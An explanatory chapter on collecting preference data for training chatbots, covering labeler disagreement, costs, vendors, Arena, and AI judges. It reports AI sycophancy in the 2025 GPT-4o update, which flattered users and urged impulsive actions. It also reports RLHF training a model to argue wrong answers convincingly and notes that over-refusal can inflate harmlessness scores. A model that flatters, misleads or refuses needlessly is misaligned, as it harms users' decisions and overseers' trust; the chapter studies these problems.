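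The same method worked much better on the forum votes. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained against it wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and model judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On a third dataset, labeled by a program, balancing barely reduced the correlation.

Adding pairs did less harm than removing them. The researchers created new pairs that ranked an answer to the question above an answer to an unrelated one, so that length did not predict which answer ranked higher. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell to 0.35 and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%. After training, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked them about as much.

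Bharadwaj and colleagues used a more targeted version of the same idea. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the rewritten one. Across the five features, the share of pairs on which reward models disagreed with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Results for flattery and lists got slightly worse. The original reward models had favored flattery less than people did and lists about as much, so training them against both moved them further from human judgment. Some apparent biases are real preferences, so a developer has to measure what people want before correcting a bias.

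### When labelers want different things

A second opinion corrects a mistake only if both people judge answers by the same criteria. Kirk and colleagues encouraged people to raise controversial topics and gave them no rules about what makes a good answer. Different people often asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists. Even when the question was the same, people's preferences differed.

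A reward model's scores don't show whether labelers consistently disagree with each other or are just careless. Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot, and 70% of labelers always prefer a secular reply while 30% always prefer a religious one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every labeler wavered, choosing the secular reply 70% of the time.

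Training then magnifies the gap. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r/β)

If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the secular reply ends up about 4,800 times as likely as the religious one. The 30% of labelers who prefer the religious reply would almost never get it. With β at 1, the policy would produce the two replies in the labelers' 70–30 proportion, but developers usually set β far lower. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum, so the imbalance is smaller in practice but still favors the secular reply.

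The usual ways to reduce noise make this problem worse. A majority vote of three labelers would choose the secular reply 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single labeler, which widens the gap in scores. Screening labelers for agreement with researchers removes careless people, but it can also remove people whose values differ from the researchers'.

Kirk and colleagues measured who is worse off when one group's ratings are used to choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small groups from a representative sample of Americans, used each group's average ratings to select one of the 21 models, and checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people in general liked less. All-male groups picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed groups. All-white groups seemed to pick models that suited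 the population slightly better on average but suited nonwhite people less well.

Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the models that answered. The experiment selected one finished model for everyone rather than training a reward model, but a single reward score averages over people in much the same way.

The 70–30 example may exaggerate how divided people are. In the five-country survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before collecting Community Alignment, participants could also choose a reply that balanced the competing values. In each country, people's overall preferences clustered around that middle position, though many clearly leaned one way or the other. A balanced reply may therefore disappoint fewer people than either extreme, if the model writes one and labelers see it.

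Developers can separate differences in values from noise if they record who made each choice. They can then ask the same person again a week later, treating a repeated answer as a preference and a changed one as probably a guess. Kirk and colleagues link every rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. In Community Alignment, 44% of the choices come with a written explanation. With either kind of record, a developer could train separate reward models for different groups, or at least find out which people a single model serves badly.

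### Can labelers judge answers they couldn't write?

The advantage of judging over writing disappears if labelers can't tell a true answer from a convincing one.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer accurate replies to persuasive false ones, using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building could injure someone. For each misconception, a language model wrote one persuasive reply supporting it and another explaining why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers chose between the two without looking anything up. None of them had stated the misconception, so they weren't defending a claim of their own. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

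A reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the detailed correction 45% of the time. When the correction merely said the claim seemed wrong, the model preferred the false reply 95% of the time across all misconceptions. Some of the listed misconceptions are debatable, such as the claim that processed food has made human diets worse, and the researchers warn that a few may be true. Each false reply was also the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary false replies would be less persuasive.

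Training can make false answers more persuasive without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterward, although its accuracy barely improved. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is too much to read in three minutes, so people relied heavily on the model's argument. Labelers working under time pressure are in a similar position.

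Even experts who spend a long time on each task often disagree. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts with graduate degrees to rank AI-written reports on computer science questions. Each task involved three reports and took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed with each other 55% of the time. Random rankings would have agreed less than half the time because ties were allowed, but 55% is still low for such careful work. Comparable evaluations of research reports have found agreement of 68% to 84%, though with different questions and judges.

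Agreement among experts also depends on what they judge. In *What Users Cannot See*, a 2026 study of emotional support from language models, two experts rated 60 replies on three qualities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user, 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem, and only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. With so few replies, the true value of that last figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. If experts disagree about how far a reply endorses the user's view, ordinary labelers are unlikely to catch subtle flattery.

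One response is to give labelers better tools. The annotator guidelines in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built open reward models, cover the use of web search and language models. With these tools, labelers should catch invented facts they would miss when working from memory, but those who rely on a language model may also adopt its mistakes.

Another approach is to replace the overall choice with questions a person can check. Hwang and colleagues had experts flag irrelevant passages in each report, then pick five to eight central claims and see whether the cited sources supported them. They conclude that overall rankings work best for comparing whole systems, where errors average out over many reports. To find out whether a particular report is accurate or complete, a developer needs to ask about that quality directly and choose judges who know the subject well.

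## Who does the labeling, and what does it cost?

Subject experts cost far more than the freelancers who made the first comparisons. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $18 an hour to rank and rate answers.

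### From freelancers to hired experts

Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace for small tasks, while Upwork lets a developer hire individual freelancers for longer periods. Firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI recruit and manage the workers themselves and sell the finished labels. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues relied mainly on about 30 regular workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, though the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons.

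OpenAI and Anthropic surveyed the people who labeled for three early projects:

| | OpenAI's summarization project | InstructGPT | Anthropic's regular workers | Anthropic's wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| College degree or higher | 85% | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% | Not given | Not given |

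These samples are small. About 80 contractors worked on the summarization project, but the nationality figures that Stiennon and colleagues report are consistent with 20 responses, including nine from Americans and six from Filipinos. The OpenAI surveys were also voluntary. Surveys count each respondent once, regardless of how many labels they produced, so they can't show whose preferences shaped the data when a few workers did most of the labeling.

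*How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how Scale started with contractors mostly in lower-income countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines. They earned pennies per task for labeling images or answering simple questions. Demand shifted toward experts as models improved, especially once developers began training reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they answer.

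Newer firms specialize in finding those experts. Mercor began in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies and now recruits professionals to produce training data. It says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists who does this work: professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, full-time employees who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

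Experts also do much work besides preference labeling, such as writing step-by-step solutions and detailed criteria for grading answers. Total spending on human data is therefore much larger than spending on comparisons. Garrett Lord, who runs the data company Handshake, told Perrigo in 2025 that each leading AI company was spending about $1 billion a year on human data. Lord sells that data, so his estimate isn't neutral.

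### Buying a set of comparisons

Lambert describes a typical purchase from a vendor:

1. The developer finds a vendor. Vendors are short of labelers, so they favor customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business.
2. The two sides sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases.
3. The vendor schedules the labelers. For mathematics, coding and other subjects in high demand, the developer has to book weeks ahead.
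4. Labeling begins with a calibration period. The developer checks the first deliveries and works with the vendor to fix problems. It should expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones.
5. New labels arrive every week for about six weeks. The developer hopes to see the model improving by week 4 or 5.

Lambert puts a small contract of this kind at about $500,000 and says the price of larger ones varies substantially. This is one practitioner's experience, and Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the money buys. Discarding data raises the cost of each comparison the developer keeps. If the first two of six equal batches are thrown out, that cost rises by 50%.

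Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Even when the data arrives, developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels they never use to train a final model.

### Why fresh outputs are harder to buy

A developer buying written answers can send a vendor a list of prompts and wait. The answers don't depend on which version of the model is in training, so they are just as useful if they arrive a month late.

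Collecting comparisons of the model's own outputs takes much more coordination. The developer has to supply the outputs and, if labelers hold conversations with the model, keep it running whenever they work. The developer also needs its training software and tests ready before the first batch of comparisons arrives, because it has to learn from each batch in time to improve the next.

Suppose a six-week contract starts with one version of the model, and the first batch of labels arrives at the end of week 1. If the developer can check the labels, retrain the model and test it within a week, labelers can start judging the new version in week 3. If those steps take four weeks, the new version isn't ready until week 6, so five of the six batches compare outputs from the original model, and the later ones add less.

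A team may not be able to postpone the work either, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes how a team new to the process can end up paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it doesn't trust, because it hasn't managed to improve the model but the labelers are already booked.

A vendor that labels fresh outputs also learns more about the developer. It can see from the prompts which subjects the developer cares about, and from the completions how well an unreleased model handles them.

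### Meta's investment in Scale AI

This exposure became a serious concern in June 2025, when Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's customers included Meta's main competitors, and they often gave it prototype products for its workers to label.

Google was the largest of those customers. It spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that Ada Derana republished as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). The sources said that Google now planned to leave, that Microsoft was backing away and that Elon Musk's xAI wanted to do the same. They cited a fear that Meta would learn its rivals' plans, but did not report a leak.

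OpenAI left Scale at least partly for a different reason. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it was phasing out its work with Scale. But a spokesperson said this had begun before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI had come to rely more on other firms, including Mercor.

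Scale told Perrigo that its commitment to protecting customer data had not changed, and it accused smaller competitors of spreading false claims. (Perrigo's article discloses that its publisher, TIME, has a technology partnership with Scale.) Lord said demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and the head of Turing, another competitor, reported potential new contracts worth $50 million. Mercor's chief executive said many AI companies now wanted to hire labelers directly to keep their data secure.

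### What one comparison costs

Research papers give some prices for short, simple comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses the price list of Google Cloud's labeling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post meant reading about 304 words, so one judgment would cost

304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 ≈ $0.67

This leaves out the cost of training labelers and the higher price of experts.

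Another way to estimate the cost is to start from a wage. *Peering Through Preferences* spent $1,000 on 2,000 choices between two answers and 4,000 ratings of single answers. If all of that went to wages at $18 an hour, it paid for about 56 hours of work. If choosing between two answers takes twice as long as rating one, each choice took 50 seconds and cost 25 cents. Four people judged each pair, so the choices cost $1 per pair.

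Two papers from 2024 give similar prices. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* reports a cost of $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or 36 cents each. *HRLAIF* reports a cost of 6.3 Chinese yuan for three people to judge a pair, or about 29 cents per judgment at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

A commercial project usually costs more, because the answers are longer and the buyer also pays for management and discarded work. A rough formula is

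cost per usable comparison = hourly wage × hours per judgment × judges per pair × vendor's markup ÷ share of pairs kept

The table applies it to three cases. The two wages are published figures, the time in the first column comes from the estimate above, and the other inputs are assumptions.

| | Quick crowd label | Careful general label | Attorney's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $18 | $18 | $400 |
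| Time per judgment | 50 seconds | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judges per pair | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vendor's markup | None | 50% | 50% |
| Share of pairs kept | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| **Cost per usable comparison** | **$0.25** | **$5.79** | **$214** |

In the middle case, a judgment costs 90 cents in wages, but the finished comparison costs almost $6. The attorney's time alone costs $100, which is also the most a single annotation could cost in 2025, according to the Reuters report.

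At these prices, $500,000 would buy about 86,000 careful general comparisons or about 2,300 from attorneys. The 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost about $950,000 at Google Cloud's rate and about $8.2 million at $5.79 each. Meta's workers also had to write prompts and hold conversations, so the lower figure is probably much too low.

### Pay and working conditions

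Labelers on the early projects seem to have been fairly satisfied. Of the 19 who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, and all were glad they had done the work. The survey was anonymous, but their employer ran it, and unhappy labelers may have already left or chosen not to respond. Bai and colleagues aimed to pay their workers well above California's minimum wage.

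Rates now vary widely, even within one field. On December 4, 2026, the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board. The board counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. These roles cover many kinds of AI training besides preference labeling, and workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours will be available.

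The Verge and New York Magazine investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* opens with Katya, a writer who faced that uncertainty. Like most of the workers interviewed, she used a pseudonym for fear of retaliation. AI had automated much of her field, content marketing. She followed an advertisement for writing jobs starting at $45 an hour to Mercor's website, but it looked suspicious, so she closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor, and an AI system interviewed her. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

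On her first project, she wrote questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for a customer that managers never named. She enjoyed it and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was canceled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment and had thought she could rely on the job.

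Her next project was closer to preference labeling. She rated chatbots' conversations with real users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. Because her last job had disappeared suddenly, she kept working until she had to sleep. Labelers who expect the work to vanish have good reason to continue when they are tired, which is likely to make their judgments less careful.

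One person's experience can't show how common these conditions are, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on U.S. data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes some of the same problems. It covers low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work, suddenly losing access to work, time pressure and unclear performance standards. It also finds that workers value the flexibility. The report covers data work in general, but unclear standards would be a particular problem in preference labeling, where labelers already disagree about what makes an answer better.

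### Why so little of the data is public

Contracts are one obstacle to publishing preference data. Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often forbid buyers from doing so, sometimes in the fine print. Buyers can avoid this restriction in some cases. Lambert's former team at the AI company Hugging Face, for example, commissioned and published a dataset called No Robots, but it contains written answers rather than comparisons.

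Many developers wouldn't publish their comparisons even if they could. In the book's chapter on synthetic data, Lambert writes that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A competitor could train on the data, or study it to learn which behavior the developer rewards and where the developer's models are weak.

Privacy is also a problem when customers write the prompts, as they mostly did for InstructGPT's comparisons. Someone asking for help with a letter may describe an illness or a dispute at work in enough detail to be recognizable without a name. A customer who lets a company train on such a message hasn't necessarily agreed to have it published.

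Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert makes the weaker claim that "very few" have, and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

OpenAI's summarization project is an early exception, or close to one. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, described how they hired and trained labelers, and provided code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. But those models only summarize and date from 2020. Meta released Llama 2 and described how it collected the comparisons, but kept the comparisons private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the labels followed Meta's instructions, or whether the model learned what the labelers preferred.

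## Can product users or AI judges supply the comparisons instead?

A popular chatbot constantly produces new outputs for its users. Developers can ask those users to judge the outputs, so they don't have to recruit labelers. They can also sample pairs as before and have another model choose between them, which makes labels cheap enough to replace after every round of training.

### Choices, thumbs and rephrased questions

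A side-by-side choice comes closest to a paid comparison. The chatbot shows two replies to the same message and asks which is better, so the developer gets a complete comparison of two outputs from the current model. But the user has to read twice as much, so the developer can't ask often.

Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with one click, but they are rating only one reply. If one user likes a soup recipe and another dislikes a tax answer, the two clicks don't form a comparison. The developer can instead train a model to predict how likely a reply is to get a thumbs-up, and use the prediction as a reward. This has the same problem as scores, because people differ in how good or bad a reply must be before they click.

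Users also give feedback unintentionally through their behavior. Someone who rephrases a question probably didn't get what they needed, though they may only have noticed that their first question was unclear. A user who leaves after one reply may be satisfied or may have given up.

| Signal | What the user does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two replies | A stated criterion, and a reason to read both replies carefully |
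| Thumbs up or down | Rates one reply | A second reply to compare, and the views of everyone who never clicks |
| Rephrasing, copying text or leaving | Carries on with their own task | Any deliberate judgment |

A company can't train its users or dismiss the careless ones, as it can with hired labelers. But users know what they meant to ask.

Users who rate replies may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 3% of users give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and 1% give it a thumbs-down, while a candid reply gets 2% of each. The flattering reply's ratings are 75% positive and the candid reply's are 50%, although 96% of users gave no rating in each case.

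### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

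OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.32 to 0.12. If the main signal's share falls to 55%, the flattering reply wins by 0.27 to 0.22, and the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

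OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same kind of feedback it had used in training. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call."

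It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the shift. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified it, and gives no result for the same update without that signal. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure. A user who is encouraged to quit a job can click thumbs-up within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

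### Arena's volunteer voters

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the reveal count toward its rankings. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, scoring each model rather than each completion. By June 2026, visitors had cast more than 10 million votes.

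Arena hides the models' names, which prevents voters from favoring a brand. It otherwise has the same problems as other user feedback. Voters are self-selected, get no definition of "better" and can vote as often as they like, so enthusiasts have more influence on the results.

Developers can also use Arena to collect judgments on models they haven't released. When LMSYS ran the site, its policy let a developer test a model anonymously and receive the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules as of April 30, 2026, still lets developers test models anonymously and says Arena shares conversation data to help developers improve them. At least one model in every matchup has to be public, so a developer never gets a vote between two versions of its own unreleased model or two samples from one version.

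The public gets less data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on two public sets, one of 100,000 votes with their conversations and one of 1.9 million results without them. The larger set can be used to rank models but not to train a reward model, because it doesn't contain the text people judged. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish every vote behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and replies. The 2026 rules mention only "a fraction" of the data. Arena has also released the full history of its leaderboards, but this contains no conversations.

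#### Can developers game the votes?

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.)

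Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by picking the highest score. The margins in that test were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Under the 2026 rules, Arena marks a tested model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after release.

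New votes remove the luck, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena sees this as a way for developers to find their best model. But in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

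Singh and colleagues also tested whether Arena's data helps a developer do well on similar prompts. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised Arena's share from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. The result still suggests that a model can learn what works on Arena without improving much in general.

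Access to this data is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena said they had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The paper's own total is close to that, at 38.6%, if models with downloadable weights (29.7%) are counted together with fully open-source ones (8.9%).

#### From research project to supplier

Arena now sells detailed evaluations to the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, though this income isn't guaranteed because customers pay for what they use. Arena's chief executive said it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which suggests that AI companies see its volunteers' votes as a partial substitute for paid labels.

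A business that depends on finding volunteers to vote is hard to copy. Yupp, the only other startup built on this kind of voting, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Arena raised another $200 million in October at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### How a model labels a pair

Developers can have an AI judge label every new pair of outputs within hours of retraining their model, whereas they can't make users click more often.

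*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by researchers at Google, describes the basic method for getting comparisons from an AI judge. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge receives instructions, a prompt and two answers marked 1 and 2. It can write down its reasoning before choosing, which made its choices match people's more often. Software then reads the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as its next word.

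AI judges often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60% for A. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, so the reward model learns that A is only slightly better, whereas a single human choice of A would record only that A won.

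The researchers estimated that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one, which they priced at 67 cents.

### From written principles to live judging

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was the first well-known use of AI labels in training an assistant. A model answered harmful requests, then criticized and revised its own answers using written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. As *RLAIF vs. RLHF* notes, the project didn't directly compare AI labels with human ones.

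In Anthropic's earlier project, workers had made tens of thousands of choices about harmful replies. Now a few researchers could write principles and have a model make such choices.

UltraFeedback (2023) used AI labels to build a public dataset. For each of about 64,000 prompts, four models wrote answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The dataset let academic groups that couldn't afford labelers train on preferences, but its answers came from a fixed set of models.

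In 2024, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI judge during training. In online AI feedback, the current policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the policy immediately learns from that choice with a method such as DPO. OpenAI tried similar live labeling with people in 2019.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested a version without comparisons. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's own probabilities. If the judge assigns a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 7, the answer gets 7.6 before rescaling. This method avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date because it doesn't use one. In a test with a small judge, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

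### Human labels against AI labels

Two studies each trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels, using the same datasets. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and had people evaluate the results. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate the results.

| Study | Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
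|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Reddit summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Helpful dialogue | Preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Harmless dialogue | Rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Preferred to the starting model | 60.2% | 59.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Anthropic's dialogues | Preferred to the starting model | 55.7% | 49.2% |

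In both studies, AI labels did about as well as human labels on summaries, but the results for dialogue differ. In the Google study, people liked the two helpful-dialogue models equally, while Xu and colleagues found that AI labels brought no improvement over the starting model. The studies used different judges, training methods and evaluators, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

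The high harmlessness score should be read with some caution. People rated each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a policy could score well by refusing too often.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

A developer can also divide the pairs between people and a judge. How it divides them matters a lot. The Google researchers got no benefit from combining the two kinds of labels compared with using human labels alone. Xu and colleagues did, by looking for the pairs their judge had probably labeled wrong:

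1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and measure how far it scores each chosen answer above the rejected one.
3. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern, so they keep it. A strongly negative gap means the reward model contradicts the label, so they reverse it.
4. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
5. The researchers train a new reward model, repeating the human labels several times so that the much larger number of AI labels doesn't drown them out. Then they look for doubtful pairs again.

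People labeled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The final reward model then relabeled the full datasets, and the researchers used DPO to train new policies on the results. These policies beat the starting model 58.1% of the time on dialogues and 62.3% on summaries, slightly more often than policies trained entirely on human labels. When people labeled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, the win rates were 52.5% and 59.8%.

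The human labels were essential. Without them, the reward model's accuracy on dialogues rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds, compared with the 87.7% it reached with them in the same experiment.

Those accuracies are surprisingly high, though. Anthropic's reward models matched only 67–74% of its workers' choices. The labels in this test were probably much more consistent than ordinary workers' labels, and routing may save less when human labels are noisy.

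In 2024, Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if it were trained on a given split of the pairs between human and AI labelers. They then used the split it predicted would work best. The mixture worked better than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

Asking several AI judges is a cheaper way to find doubtful labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) does this for grammar correction, training only on pairs where all three AI votes agree. Four people then checked 100 pairs. Where they reached a consensus, unanimous AI labels matched it 77.4% of the time (apparently 24 of 31 pairs) and split labels 57.9% (apparently 11 of 19). With so few pairs, the gap could be partly luck.

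### A large recipe from 2025

Some developers use people mainly to guide the judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, many of which already had AI labels. People carefully labeled a small set, and the researchers then trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it against the human labels.

The researchers used the reward model's mistakes to decide where to add data. For every human-labeled pair the model got wrong, software retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. For a pair it got right with probability p, the number was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so software retrieved four pairs when p was 60% and one when it was 90%. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs, and they processed the rest of the pool without any more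 human work.

The final selection contained 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back raised the average to 88.6, so many of those pairs had apparently been mislabeled. These tests measure how well a reward model picks answers, and a higher score doesn't guarantee a better policy.

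The researchers also compared kinds of labeling in the first round. Filtering the data with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled pairs improved it by 0.9 points more than using the judges alone.

In a second experiment, people had a large advantage over AI judges only when they worked with AI tools. When people saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added just 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the samples of data. Their labels added 3.2 points when they also had model-written guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants.

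### Building pairs from scored samples

In many current recipes, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, has a judge or reward model score them, and uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a low-scoring answer as the rejected one. UltraFeedback's four scored answers per prompt are suited to this kind of pairing, and Cohere did something similar with its own models' completions for Command A.

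The method gives a clearer contrast than two random samples, but as with private testing on Arena, the highest score is partly luck. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 1.4 points on average, and the policy will learn to prefer one answer over another that is just as good.

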